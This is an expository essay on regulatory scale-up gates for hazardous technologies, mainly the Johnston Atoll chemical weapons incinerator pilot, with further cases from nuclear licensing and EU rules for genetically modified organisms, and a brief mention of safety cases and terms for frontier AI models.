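# Requiring a Verified Pilot Before a Hazardous Technology Is Scaled Up

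## What a scale-up gate is and why regulators use one

A scale-up gate is a rule that forbids a defined expansion of a technology until a defined pilot has passed a defined test. The pilot is the first or a smaller version of the technology, such as a single plant, a field trial of a modified crop, or an early reactor of a new type. Legislatures have written such rules for hazards that are hard to assess on paper and hard to reverse once they have spread, including those from destroying chemical weapons and releasing genetically modified organisms.

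A scale-up gate has five parts: a pilot, evidence that its operators must collect, acceptance criteria, an authority that decides whether the pilot has met them, and a ban on some expansion until the authority has decided. In stricter gates, the evidence comes from operational verification, which means running the real process rather than relying only on analysis or component tests. The acceptance criteria are the results that count as passing. The rule or the regulator should set them before the test begins, because otherwise whoever reads the results can choose a pass mark to fit them.

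European law on genetically modified organisms has all five elements. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), the pilot is a field trial at the research stage, in ecosystems that the product could later affect. The evidence is an evaluation of the trial in terms of human health and the environment. Each member state designates an authority that must give its consent. Until the gate is passed, no one may place the organism on the market, which broadly means handing it to third parties, whether for payment or free of charge. The acceptance criteria are less firm than the other elements, because the preamble calls for "satisfactory" field testing but sets no numerical threshold.

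The expansion can take three forms. The simplest is building more copies, as when an operator with one plant builds seven more to the same drawings. The United States Code's chapter *Chemical and Biological Warfare Program* (1994) contains a gate for this case. It barred the Army from testing equipment at its other chemical weapons plants, except at one site in Utah, until a plant on Johnston Atoll, in the Pacific, had verified the process.

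A gate is harder to apply when scaling up means building larger units, because the pilot is then smaller than the units that follow it. When American utilities kept proposing bigger reactors, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Power Levels of Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (1973) advised them not to exceed a core output of 3,800 megawatts of heat until the industry had enough experience with large plants. The Commission both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power at the time.

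Wider exposure means that more people, or more of the natural world, come into contact with a technology, even if the technology itself stays the same. The European Parliament and Council set a "step by step" principle for modified organisms, under which developers gradually loosen containment and enlarge the release, taking each step only if the evaluation of earlier steps supports it. Even small releases call for caution, according to the preamble to the legislation, because living organisms can reproduce and cross borders, and the effects may be irreversible.

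### Why a licence for each plant falls short

Licensing hazardous plants one at a time does not ensure that regulators learn from early plants before approving later ones, as the early history of American nuclear power shows. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes how the Atomic Energy Commission judged applications case by case because reactor technology was too new for general standards. The Commission granted a company a construction permit if its application gave "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run at the chosen site without undue risk. It granted an operating licence once the company had built the plant and the Commission had found that it fully met the safety requirements. Reviewers studied each plant's site, specifications, operating plan and safety features, but they did not have to wait until earlier plants of the same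 kind had run long enough to provide useful experience.

By 1973, nuclear plant designs had grown from about 600 megawatts of electricity in 1965 to slightly above 1,300, as the Atomic Energy Commission (1973) noted in a December revision of its guide. The first plants of the 1,100-megawatt class were only then starting up. Each application went through its own review, but designs still grew faster than operating experience accumulated.

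Building several plants to the same design adds a further risk, that all of them will share a flaw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each plant has a one-in-ten chance of hiding a serious flaw and that an operator builds eight. If the flaws come from independent construction accidents, the chance of at least one bad plant is about 57 per cent, but the chance that all eight are bad is one in a hundred million. If the flaw is in the shared drawings, the failures are correlated: there is a 90 per cent chance that all eight plants are sound and a 10 per cent chance that all eight are bad. A regulator who looks at the plants one at a time sees no difference, because the average number of bad plants is 0.8 in both cases.

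This same correlation makes a pilot worth running, because one good test of the first plant can expose a flaw that all eight share. If the flaws were independent, the operator would learn nothing about the other seven plants from that test.

The French utility EDF, for example, runs its reactors in series that share a design. ASN, the French nuclear safety authority, counts eight reactors in the P4 series, twelve in P'4 and four in N4. Late in 2021, EDF found cracks in the emergency cooling pipes of Civaux 1, an N4 reactor. The cause was stress corrosion, in which metal under load cracks in a particular chemical environment. The pipes were made of a stainless steel that engineers consider resistant to it. EDF shut down all four N4 reactors and brought forward the outages of several others, ASN reported in its review of 2022. *EDF shuts down reactors on discovery of pipe defects*, published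 by Global Construction Review, reports that the two N4 reactors at Chooz had to stop because they use the same system as Civaux. ASN saw the episode as an illustration of what a "generic problem" in several reactors at once can do to a country's electricity supply, apart from the safety of any one reactor.

The shared design's role in the cracking is less certain than the shutdowns suggest. EDF's investigation in 2022 pointed to the geometry of the pipes and the heat stresses on them, and the trade journal Nuclear Engineering International reported that the cracking affected the N4 and P'4 series most. But Simon's account to American regulators on behalf of ASN, *Stress Corrosion Cracking in French Reactors* (2024), was more mixed. Inspectors had by then examined 972 welds and found 54 cracks more than 2 millimetres deep. Some pipe layouts where hot and cooler water settle in layers had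 the most cracks. But the deep cracks, of 6 millimetres or more, were all in welds that builders had repaired during manufacturing. The worst, at Penly 1, went 23 millimetres into a pipe wall 20 to 25 millimetres thick. Simon called the root cause very difficult to understand and thought several factors were probably at work.

A pilot plant could in principle have revealed a bad layout, though perhaps not if the cracks needed years to grow, and it could not have revealed a bad repair at a later plant. EDF found the first cracks by accident during a ten-yearly inspection, while checking a weld for a different kind of damage.

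Timing also affects how much work a correction takes. In its existing reactors, EDF had to cut out and replace every pipe with cracks that could threaten its integrity. EDF also plans to build six reactors of a new model, the EPR2, and possibly eight more. Simon reported that the company had not yet signed contracts for the EPR2's pipework or finished its design, so it could still incorporate most of the lessons by changing the plans.

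Opponents of the two-step licence argued from the start that money already spent can also sway regulators' judgement. In 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied for a permit to build a fast breeder, an advanced reactor that makes more fuel than it burns, near Detroit and Toledo. The Commission's expert advisers found too little information to give assurance that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. Walker and Wellock recount that, while the application was still under review, the Commission's chairman told Congress that the company had spent eight million dollars and that he planned to attend the ground-breaking. The Commission then voted three to one to grant a conditional permit. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, explained that waiting for reasonable assurance "might delay a very important program".

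Labour unions challenged the permit, and the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). The majority upheld the permit, holding that the law allowed the Commission to wait until the operating licence to make a definitive safety finding. It saw no danger in waiting, because the company was building at its own risk and the Commission had no authority to consider the company's investment when deciding on the licence. Justice Douglas dissented, calling this unrealistic. He wrote that once millions have been invested in a plant, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and that no agency wants to be responsible for an expensive plant that goes unused.

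The majority described what officials may lawfully consider, while Douglas described what they are likely to do, so both could be right. The Commission's conduct in 1956 gives Douglas some support, although the Commission was also eager to see private reactors built and might have rushed the permit through even if the company had spent nothing. A gate partly relieves the pressure that money already spent puts on officials, because when they judge the design, the amount at stake is closer to the price of one plant than of eight. But the pilot is still expensive, its sponsors still want it to pass, and waiting for the result has its own disadvantages.

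### Rules that resemble a gate

A scale-up gate makes approval of other plants, or of a larger or wider version, depend on how the first plant performs, while an ordinary licence covers only whether one plant may run. The distinction can blur when a single plant has to pass a series of gates. In the breeder case, the U.S. Supreme Court majority was reassured by a regulation under which the reactor would reach its full 100,000 kilowatts in steps, with a public hearing at each step and no further increase until the Commission was satisfied.

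A moratorium also forbids expansion, but no test result ends it. The limit on reactor size was somewhere between a moratorium and a gate. Its first version, issued in May 1973, called for "sufficient experience" but set no date or test. In December the Atomic Energy Commission ruled out applications for larger plants before 1 January 1979. It promised to review the operating history of large plants and give two years' notice before accepting any applications. The review still had no pass mark, and applicants had no legal duty to follow the limit because it was in a regulatory guide. The Commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, dropped the limit in *Regulatory Guide: Withdrawal* (2007), 28 years after the earliest date for lifting it. By then the industry had gained substantial experience with large plants, and the agency's staff had approved bigger designs case by case.

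A ban does not become a scale-up gate just because a certificate can lift it. A 1983 law, also in the United States Code, barred the production of binary chemical weapons, which combine two chemicals, before October 1985. After that, production was allowed only if the President certified to Congress that it was essential to the national interest. The certificate concerned the country's need for the weapons, not the performance of a pilot.

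Monitoring after deployment begins once a technology has passed the gate. For modified organisms, the European Parliament and Council require field trials before marketing, then a monitoring plan to trace delayed or unforeseen effects. Monitoring can catch problems that take longer to appear than any pilot lasts, as the French weld inspections did. But by then the copies have been built or the organism has been released, and the finding helps only if somebody can still act on it. The law's preamble recommends only that "means should be sought" to retrieve a released organism.

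Of the tools related to a scale-up gate, the safety case is the easiest to mistake for one. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as an ordered argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. An authority can base a yes-or-no decision on a safety case, which may well include pilot results but does not have to. Its evidence can be analysis, expert opinion and laboratory tests, and a developer can write one before the system exists. The developer also chooses the argument. Buhl and colleagues count this flexibility as a strength because methods can change as the technology does. They also report the complaint that safety cases give a false sense of assurance, since a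 sound one is very difficult to write or review. A gate is cruder because it requires a particular result from a particular installation.

### Terms from artificial intelligence

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that computers adjust during training. A training run is one continuous process of computing a model's parameters. Reinforcement learning, or RL, is the stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and the computers adjust its parameters to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Developers train models on a training cluster, a large group of linked AI chips, usually in one data centre.

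In a staged release, a developer widens access to a finished model in steps. As long as users can reach the model only through the developer's own service, the developer can narrow or end that access. Open weights are parameters that a developer has published for anyone to download, and the developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

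## The Johnston Atoll test: one incinerator verified before the others could start

In November 1985 Congress ordered the Department of Defense to destroy the American stockpile of chemical weapons. The Army stored these weapons at eight mainland depots and on Johnston Atoll, a US possession about 800 miles southwest of Hawaii. It considered moving everything to one or two central sites but worried about accidents on the way, and in 1988 it chose to build an incinerator at each of the nine storage sites. It put the first on Johnston Atoll because the place was remote and the munitions there were deteriorating, according to *Chemical Weapons* (1991), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

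### What the law held back

Public Law 100-180, passed in December 1987, required the Secretary of Defense to certify that the programme's plan included operational verification. The tests had to demonstrate that the process could safely destroy the different agents and munitions while meeting all environmental requirements. The law did not require the mainland plants to wait for the results. Congress added that requirement in September 1988, in section 118 of Public Law 100-456.

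Under the ban as written in the United States Code, the Secretary of the Army may not carry out "equipment prove out and systems test" at any other destruction plant until he "successfully completes" operational verification at Johnston Atoll. In this shakedown, also called systemization, engineers run the machinery on harmless substitutes before any live agent arrives. Since no plant could sensibly burn nerve agent without a shakedown, the ban also kept agent out of the mainland plants. The Army could still build plants, buy furnaces and apply for permits. It started building its second incinerator, at Tooele in Utah, in 1989, the year before the Johnston plant burned its first rocket.

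Congress exempted one installation, the Chemical Agent Munitions Disposal System, also at Tooele. The Army had used this small experimental plant since 1979 to test equipment for the incinerators, and the ban might otherwise have stopped that work.

After the Johnston tests succeeded, the Secretary of Defense had to send the Armed Services committees of both houses a report certifying that the prove-out was complete. As the law was worded, the ban ended when the tests succeeded, and the certification only reported that success. Congress did not reserve a vote on the matter. Nor did it define success, since the section sets no destruction rate, emission limit or minimum number of munitions. The section also names no outside judge, so the department that owned the plant decided whether it had passed.

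The Pentagon had planned to finish verification by 31 December 1990. Section 118 required the Secretary to notify the committees immediately if he foresaw a delay, but it set no other consequence for finishing late. It also moved the deadline for destroying the whole stockpile from September 1994 to April 1997, which was later extended to July 1999 and then to the end of 2004. Throughout these changes, Congress kept the requirement that one incinerator be verified before the others could start.

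### How the plant worked and what it burned

In a process called reverse assembly, workers unpacked the munitions by hand, and machines did most of the disassembly in a room built to withstand an explosion. The National Academies' *The Present Baseline System*, a chapter by the scientific committee that advised the Army, describes three streams of material. The machines drained the liquid agent and sent it to one furnace. Blades cut each rocket into seven pieces so that it would burn instead of detonating, and the explosives and propellant went to a rotating kiln. A third furnace heated the emptied metal casings until they were clean enough to sell as scrap. The plant also had a furnace for contaminated packing material, known as dunnage, and a unit that dried the salty waste water from the exhaust scrubbers.

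The Army ran four test campaigns between 16 July 1990 and 6 March 1993, covering the three main agents in the stockpile: the nerve agents GB (sarin) and VX, and mustard, which blisters the skin. The counts below come from the National Academies, and the rates come from GAO's audits and *Chemical Weapons Disposal* (Warren, 1995), a GAO director's testimony to a House subcommittee.

| Munition and agent | Destroyed | Duration | Hourly rate | Hourly goal |
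|---|---|---|---|---|
| M55 rockets, GB | 7,490 | 7 months | 7 on average, 13 in the best month | 24 |
| M55 rockets, VX | 13,889 | 19 weeks | 12.2 or 19.6, depending on the method | 24 |
| One-ton containers, mustard | 67 | 4 weeks | not given | not given |
| 105-millimetre shells, mustard | 18,949 | 22 weeks | 35 | 56 |

The Army extended the GB campaign from 16 weeks to 32 but still fell about 2,500 rockets short of its target of 9,984. Unscheduled shutdowns took up 900 hours. The worst problem came from the rockets' aluminium parts, which melted in the kiln, ran onto the conveyor belt below and hardened with the remains of the fibreglass launch tubes. The resulting jams caused 248 hours of downtime. Sections of the kiln also expanded at different rates as they heated, which stretched or broke the bolts between them three times. Salt and rust narrowed an exhaust duct from 24 inches to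 6.

Army officials told GAO that some of these faults had not appeared earlier because the experimental plant at Tooele had processed munitions too slowly to cause them, and the Johnston plant's own shakedown had used no live agent. This is good evidence for requiring a full-scale pilot with the real material, because the Army had already tried two more limited kinds of test and neither had revealed these faults.

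After the GB campaign, an allegation about defective welds in critical piping stopped the tests for another six months. Investigators found that a limited number of welds did not meet the specification, and the Army corrected them. The Army's schedule had allowed no time for such a stoppage at Johnston or any later plant.

The plant ran faster in the VX campaign but kept breaking down. *Army Has Hard Time Meeting Terms Of EPA Permit at Johnston Island* (1997), an article in the local newsletter Environment Hawai'i, quotes GAO's finding that the plant did not run on 32 of 105 scheduled days. In January 1992 an explosion blew a 24-by-8-inch hole in the kiln and closed it for 16 days. The plan called for only ten hours of operation a day, but in the full-rate phase the plant reached that on fewer than 30 per cent of days.

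MITRE, a not-for-profit corporation that the Army had hired to evaluate the tests, put this campaign's destruction rate at 19.6 rockets an hour in a draft report. GAO used the method in the original test plan and got 12.2. The difference depends on which idle hours are counted. Pat Costner, a chemist who advised Greenpeace and had obtained MITRE's reports, found 472.8 hours of rocket processing in the campaign and 1,496.4 hours of downtime. Dividing the 13,889 rockets by the processing hours alone gives 29 an hour, which would have beaten the goal. GAO asked the Army to apply the test plan's criteria in the two mustard campaigns, and the Army did so.

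Mustard caused a different problem, because some of it had turned to gel during decades in storage and would not drain. Workers in protective suits had to push wooden dipsticks into the one-ton containers to estimate how much was left, a job the designers had meant to automate. The casings then went into the metal furnace holding more agent than its design limit of 5 per cent.

The plant did much better on emissions. Its permit allowed 180 milligrams of particles per cubic metre of exhaust, and the highest reading in the furnace tests was 10.9. The reported destruction of nerve agent in the liquid furnace also exceeded the target of 99.9999 per cent. Monitors never detected agent beyond the second of the six charcoal filters for air from the explosion-proof room.

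Containment inside the building was less reliable. Costner went through MITRE's reports on the GB campaign and counted 32 occasions when agent reached corridors that workers used, and at least one apparent release from the stack while its monitor was out of order. The advisory committee acknowledged "mishaps and mistakes" but concluded that the plant's several layers of protection had kept hazards from workers and the surrounding community. Neither reading is quite neutral, because Costner opposed incineration and the committee belonged to the National Research Council, the Academies' research arm, which had endorsed the method in 1984. They also measured different things, since Costner counted containment failures and the committee looked for harm.

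During 151 days of testing with mustard shells, the stack alarms went off 55 times for agent above the limit, and every alarm was false. The National Academies warned that false alarms could make operators complacent and reluctant to stop work, particularly when they had production goals to meet.

### A pass with unfinished business

In its May 1993 summary report, MITRE found "no apparent fundamental safety, environmental, or process-related problems" with using the technology on the island. In July the advisory committee said the tests had provided additional assurance of safe disposal and recommended that the Army begin the shakedown at Tooele. The Secretary of Defense sent his certificate to Congress in August.

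*Chemical Demilitarization (Chem Demil)*, part of the 1997 annual report of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, called the Johnston test adequate and endorsed MITRE's finding. But the Army had declared the plant operational in March 1993, and the programme did not come under the Pentagon's central oversight until December 1994.

None of these reviewers failed the plant for missing its destruction rates, which seems a fair reading of the law. Congress had asked whether the process was safe and clean, and speed was mainly a matter of budgets and schedules (though a slow plant also leaves weapons in storage for longer). Passing a plant with parts that had never worked properly is harder to defend. By the end of the tests, the Army had not shown that either the packing furnace or the unit that dried the waste water worked satisfactorily. The committee recommended that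 the Army prove both systems, or find another way to dispose of the waste, before it brought agent into the copy of the plant at Tooele.

The Army planned to run the mainland plants 24 hours a day, but GAO's *Chemical Weapons Destruction* (1993) pointed out that the Johnston plant had rarely kept to its ten-hour schedule. GAO recommended extending the tests to round-the-clock operation. The Department of Defense refused, saying this would require modifying the environmental permits, which it considered uneconomic. GAO had also asked the Army to delay buying equipment for later plants until it had analysed the 24-hour results. The department instead made those purchases conditional on six months of successful full-rate production at Johnston after the tests.

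The plant's later record suggests that GAO was right to doubt the test figures. Warren put the rate during testing at 17 rockets an hour. The Army then lowered its projection for regular operations to about 10, and from January 1994 to May 1995 the plant averaged 7. A detonation and a build-up of glassy slag in the liquid furnace accounted for much of the shortfall. In March 1994 the plant also released 11.6 milligrams of GB into the atmosphere. The Environmental Protection Agency cited that release in a violation notice a year later and sought fines of $122,300 on three counts.

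After the Johnston tests, the Army nevertheless decided that later plants of the same type would need only systemization with surrogate chemicals, and no operational verification of their own. This decision fit poorly with MITRE's conclusion, reported by DOT&E, that the Johnston tests had run into problems, specific to particular munitions and agents, that nobody could have foreseen from the earlier trials with simulants. The Army could reply that the pilot had now exposed those problems, so a later plant only had to show that its builders had followed the corrected design. That argument holds for munitions that the pilot had burned and for equipment that stayed the same. DOT&E wanted tests at later sites to cover any munition or process that was new there. It also wanted the trial burns with live agent, which the states required for their permits, to count as part of the formal operational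 test.

### What changed at Tooele

Tooele, which held 42 per cent of the stockpile, was the first plant to benefit from the pilot. The National Research Council's *Review of Systemization of the Tooele Chemical Agent Disposal Facility* (1996) describes each change, and many were direct responses to failures on the atoll.

Several failures in tracking munitions at Johnston had let improperly processed ones into the furnaces. At Tooele, a rocket could not leave the draining station until sensors confirmed it was empty, and other interlocks limited how fast munitions entered the furnaces. A bubbling device replaced the dipstick for measuring leftover agent in the large containers. Designers moved valves and gauges to where a person in a protective suit could reach them, after operators at Johnston had failed to watch an awkwardly placed agent flow gauge. The unit for drying waste water got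 four filter houses instead of two. The packing furnace got a stronger ram because a box had once jammed in the doorway at Johnston and caught fire.

The most serious problem was slag. Johnston's liquid furnace had a sloping floor so that molten slag would run out, but after construction on the atoll had begun, experiments at a small plant at Tooele showed that the slag would solidify first. Workers at Johnston had to let the furnace cool, climb in and remove the slag by hand. Doing the same at the new Tooele incinerator would have limited its liquid furnace to 30 per cent of its peak design throughput, so engineers designed a heated drain with a remote-controlled drill. The Army did not test the drain at Johnston, and because engineers could find no adequate substitute for real slag, its first proper trial would come when the new incinerator was already burning nerve agent.

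The Army tested other fixes at the atoll first. It modified the drying unit and completed its tests, and in December 1994 it ran trial burns in the packing furnace and detected no agent in the stack. Both successes came more than a year after the certificate. In 1997, however, the plant's manager told Environment Hawai'i that the packing furnace was not working and that the plant burned its small amounts of contaminated waste in the metal furnace.

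Some hazards at Tooele came to light through a site-specific risk assessment rather than the pilot. The assessment found that flammable vapour could collect in the airlock of the metal furnace and that an earthquake might shake a propane tank loose. It also found a danger in the Weteye bomb, a thin-walled aluminium weapon filled with GB. The casing could melt in the furnace, and the molten aluminium might react explosively with the liquid agent. The Army rearranged its schedule to keep these bombs out of the first campaign. The four Johnston campaigns had included no bombs, so they could hardly have revealed this danger. A pilot provides strong evidence about the munitions it processes but much weaker evidence about the rest of the stockpile.

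The shakedown at Tooele lasted from August 1993 to June 1996, and the plant began burning agent in August 1996. DOT&E observed the shakedown but did not evaluate it independently, because testing was already under way when the Pentagon took over supervision. It accepted the conclusion of the Army's own evaluators that no open issue prevented the plant from proceeding. Tooele's shakedown therefore had less outside scrutiny than the Johnston Atoll pilot, although Utah's regulators partly made up for this. They had an office at the site, and at least 16 trial burns dominated the schedule for the first two years. Rockets had to wait longer than other munitions because some of their launch tubes contained PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, and a dispute over PCB emissions held up the rocket permit. In its 1997 report, DOT&E did not expect formal approval until May 1998.

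The Chemical Weapons Working Group, a coalition opposed to incineration, also sued in federal court in Utah in 1996 to keep the plant from starting. The judge refused a preliminary injunction, and the Army went ahead. Opponents had more success in state legislatures. Kentucky and Indiana passed laws requiring the Army to demonstrate that burning chemical weapons had no acute or chronic effects on health before it could get a permit. The Centers for Disease Control estimated that this would take a 30-year study, and the Johnston results could not meet the requirement.

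### The bill, and the rockets in storage

In 1985 the Army expected to destroy the whole stockpile for $1.7 billion. Its estimate rose to $3.1 billion in 1988, $6.5 billion in 1991 and $11.9 billion by July 1995, when the Army had spent about $2 billion and destroyed 2 per cent of the weapons.

Warren gave the House subcommittee five reasons for the cost increases and delays, including the late completion of the Johnston tests, which took 31 months instead of the planned 16. The others were extra safety measures, persistent technical problems that slowed disposal, the requirement to clean and dismantle the plants afterwards, and better filters. He did not say how much each added to the cost, but an earlier GAO breakdown gives a rough idea of scale. The estimate grew by $3.34 billion between 1988 and 1991, and the Johnston plant accounted for $287 million of that, or about 9 per cent. Construction,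 operations and equipment installation at the other sites each grew by more.

That 9 per cent is an imperfect measure of what the gate cost. It leaves out the expense of keeping the rest of the programme going while the tests overran, but it includes the cost of destroying weapons that the Army had to destroy anyway. Environment Hawai'i's *Over Budget and Behind Schedule, JACADS' Cost Now Exceeds $1 Billion* (1997) put the likely total for the Johnston plant at about $1.3 billion, which paid for a working incinerator as well as a test. By November 2000 the plant had destroyed everything stored on the atoll, 412,732 munitions and containers in all, according to the National Research Council's *Closure and Johnston Atoll Chemical Agent Disposal System* (2002).

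Some of the increase came from better information. In 1988 the Army expected the shakedowns at all its plants to take 76 staff-years. After its experience at Johnston, and with stricter rules for testing and training, it expected 639. The work would have needed those people even without the requirement to verify one plant first, and the pilot let the Army learn how many it needed before it staffed eight more plants.

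Delay was also dangerous. The M55 rocket was the most dangerous item in the stockpile because it leaked more than any other munition and the Army could not readily separate its propellant from the nerve agent. The propellant contains a stabilizer that breaks down with age, and without enough of it the rocket can ignite by itself. The Army had declared the rockets obsolete in 1982 but a decade later still had them at five mainland depots: Tooele, Anniston in Alabama, Pine Bluff in Arkansas, Umatilla in Oregon and Blue Grass in Kentucky.

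Nobody knew how long the weapons would stay safe in storage. The Army maintained that they would until 2004, but GAO found in December 1994 that nobody had taken field samples of the rocket propellant since 1989, and that the analysis did not account for leaking munitions. In 1990, Congress had already required a contingency plan in case the weapons began to deteriorate faster before a full-scale disposal system was ready. It also added a site-by-site safety assessment to the Army's annual report, but it did not add an emergency exception to the requirement that the Johnston Atoll incinerator be verified before the others could start.

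The verification requirement probably did not delay destruction of the rockets much, except at Tooele, Utah. GAO warned in 1991 that every delay at Johnston would push back the whole programme by a corresponding amount. But in the Army's schedule of that year, no mainland plant except Tooele was due to start its shakedown before November 1994, more than a year after the requirement was met in August 1993. The other plants were waiting for state permits and construction. The Army might have planned earlier dates without the requirement, but it would still have needed the permits.

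Even at Tooele, the ban explains only part of the delay. The 1991 schedule had construction ending in August 1992 and disposal starting in February 1994, but the plant began burning agent two and a half years late. About a year of that delay had built up by the time the ban ended, but construction was also late and finished only in 1993. Most of the remaining delay came from the shakedown, which took 34 months instead of 18, partly because of improvements that the pilot had shown were necessary.

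### Pilot plants with no copies waiting

In 1992, while the Johnston tests were still running, Congress required the Army to use an alternative to incineration at the sites with small stockpiles if one proved significantly safer, cost no more and could finish by the deadline. The main candidate was neutralization, which breaks the agent down chemically instead of burning it. In January 1997 the Pentagon authorized planning for neutralization pilot plants at Aberdeen in Maryland, which held only mustard in bulk containers, and Newport in Indiana, which held only VX.

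Pueblo in Colorado and Blue Grass in Kentucky were harder cases because they stored assembled munitions, which contained explosives or propellant as well as agent. In 1996 Congress created a separate programme to find alternatives to incineration for such weapons, and construction at both sites was on hold while it worked. The National Research Council reported in 2002 that the choice of technology was still open. The Department of Defense eventually chose neutralization for both sites and officially named each facility a "pilot plant". Both finished in the summer of 2023, Blue Grass last, completing the destruction of the declared American stockpile. Each pilot plant destroyed the entire stockpile at its own depot, and no other plant was waiting for its results.

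## What is forbidden until the pilot passes, and what the wait costs

While the Johnston Atoll tests ran, the Army could build its mainland incinerators but could not start their shakedowns. Congress could have imposed the restriction earlier, by refusing to fund a second plant until the first had passed, or later, by letting every plant burn agent at a reduced rate. The stage at which work must stop largely determines how much money the owner loses if the pilot fails and how much time everyone loses if it passes.

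The table lists a project's steps in order, from the first funding to the last copy. Each row assumes that, until the pilot has passed, the law forbids the owner to take that step with the copies but allows every step above it.

| Step the owner may not take | What the gate saves if the pilot fails | What the gate risks |
|---|---|---|
| Funding the copies | Almost everything, including design work | Engineers and suppliers leave, and the owner has to replace them after the pilot passes |
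| Getting the design approved | Plants built to faulty drawings | Buyers cannot commit to a design that may still change |
| Construction | Concrete, steel and machinery | The whole construction period comes after the wait |
| Testing with harmless substitutes | The cost of hiring and training crews | Finished plants stand idle, and their own building faults stay hidden |
| First operation | Harm to workers and neighbours, and contaminated equipment | The owner has spent nearly all the money and presses for permission |
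| Full power | The worst accidents | People near the copies already bear part of the hazard |
| Copies beyond the first few | The cost of repeating a flaw across a whole series | The first few plants may all have the flaw, and factories lose orders between batches |

An early gate saves money but delays the project more than a late one. Suppose each copy of a pilot plant takes four years to build and the pilot needs 18 months of tests. If building and testing start together, the tests add nothing to the schedule, but they may reveal a flaw when the copies are already more than a third finished. If the owner has to wait for the tests before pouring concrete, the copies arrive 18 months later, but the owner doesn't have to tear anything out.

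First operation is the hardest step to undo. Before a reactor first runs, workers can walk up to a faulty valve and replace it, but afterward much of the equipment is radioactive and the same job may need shielding and remote tools. Nerve agent contaminates an incinerator and makes repairs harder in much the same way. A gate just before first operation therefore still catches flaws while repairs are fairly cheap, provided that the pilot has run with the real material.

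Nuclear power is useful for comparing these positions because American regulators have put checks at most of them. Few of those checks are scale-up gates, and one recent rule instead offers an easier review to developers that have already run a pilot.

### Proof by analysis or by prototype

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) will not approve a novel reactor until its developer has shown that the safety features work. The requirement is in section 50.43(e) of the agency's regulations, *Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications* (eCFR). It covers designs that differ significantly from the light-water reactors, cooled by ordinary water, that the agency licensed before 1997, and designs with "simplified, inherent, passive, or other innovative" ways of staying safe. A passive feature needs no pumps. For example, water can drain by gravity from a tank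 onto an overheating core.

A developer can meet the requirement without building a plant. It has to demonstrate the performance of each safety feature through analysis, test programmes, experience or a combination, and show that the features work acceptably together. It also needs enough data to check the computer codes that predict the plant's behaviour during normal running, sudden changes and specified accidents. The data have to cover the equilibrium core, the state a reactor reaches after several refuellings, when each cycle has the same mix of fresh and used fuel.

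The alternative is to test a prototype plant over the same range of conditions. The eCFR defines a prototype as a plant that resembles the standard design "in all features and size" but may have additional safety features. Since nobody yet knows how it will behave, the NRC may impose extra requirements on its site, equipment and operation during the test period. These could include a remote location, another barrier against leaks or a limit on power.

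Section 50.43(e) demands more of a prototype than the Johnston Atoll law does. The NRC wants results from upsets, accident sequences and a core that has reached equilibrium, whereas Congress never listed the conditions in which the incinerator had to work. But a developer that can persuade the agency with analysis and component tests never has to run a complete plant before approval. If that evidence falls short, the agency must withhold approval until a prototype has run.

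The choice is understandable, because a full-size prototype costs about as much as a commercial plant and nobody should deliberately cause a severe accident in one to test it. But analysis is most likely to miss problems that nobody anticipated, such as the molten aluminium that jammed the kiln at Johnston Atoll.

When a company must prove its safety features depends on the kind of licence it seeks. Section 50.43(e) applies to design certifications, standard design approvals, and manufacturing, operating and combined licences, but not to construction permits. A company that takes the older two-step route can therefore start building before it has finished proving its safety features, much as the builders of the breeder near Detroit did in 1956. It has to meet the requirement when it applies to operate. A company that wants a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation,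 has to prove its design before it gets the licence.

### Acceptance criteria before fuel, then power in steps

A combined licence spares the owner a second full review of the finished plant. In exchange, the licence contains a list of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC). Under section 52.103(g) of the eCFR's *Operation under a combined license*, the owner may not operate the plant until the commissioners find that it meets the acceptance criteria. Engineers call this kind of step a hold point.

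Vogtle 3 in Georgia, the first Westinghouse AP1000 reactor in the United States, had 398 of these items. According to POWER's *Vogtle 3 Gets NRC's Approval to Begin Operation*, the operator reported the work complete on 29 July 2022, and the NRC issued its finding the following week. World Nuclear News' *Georgia Power takes next step for Vogtle 4* explains that most of a plant's criteria come from the certified design and the rest from its site. NRC staff review every notice from the owner that an item is finished, and inspectors check selected work at the plant.

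Outsiders have a narrow opportunity to object. The NRC must publish a notice at least 180 days before the scheduled fuel loading, and NRC's *Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria (ITAAC)* gives the usual target as 210 days. Anyone whose interests the plant may affect then has 60 days to request a hearing. The request must show, on its face, that the plant fails or will fail a particular criterion and that the failure would undermine reasonable assurance of adequate protection. Even if the commissioners grant a hearing, they can let the plant run in the meantime if they judge it safe enough.

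Everyone can read the criteria before the builder pours the first concrete. Meeting them shows only that the builder has built the plant the NRC licensed, so a mistake in the licensed design could pass all 398 items if it appeared only under nuclear heat. Vogtle 4 needed a separate finding from Vogtle 3, but it did not need a year of good operation at Vogtle 3 first.

The plant has no fuel at this stage, so crews warm the coolant to working temperature with heat from the circulating pumps. This test is the nuclear counterpart of the incinerators' shakedown with harmless liquids. It reveals leaks, bad welds and sticking valves, but it cannot show how the core behaves.

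Testing comes next, in stages. According to the NRC's guide to these programmes, applicants must submit plans for the tests before fuel loading and for initial operation. Typically the crew loads fuel, brings the reactor to criticality (the point at which the chain reaction sustains itself) and takes measurements at very low power. It then raises the power in steps, pausing at levels such as 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent to compare the results with predictions before going higher. A reactor that has run only at low power has less heat to remove after a shutdown and has built up less radioactive material, so a flaw found early does less damage. The steps also take little time. But they come after the owner has paid for the whole plant, when Justice Douglas's "momentum" is greatest.

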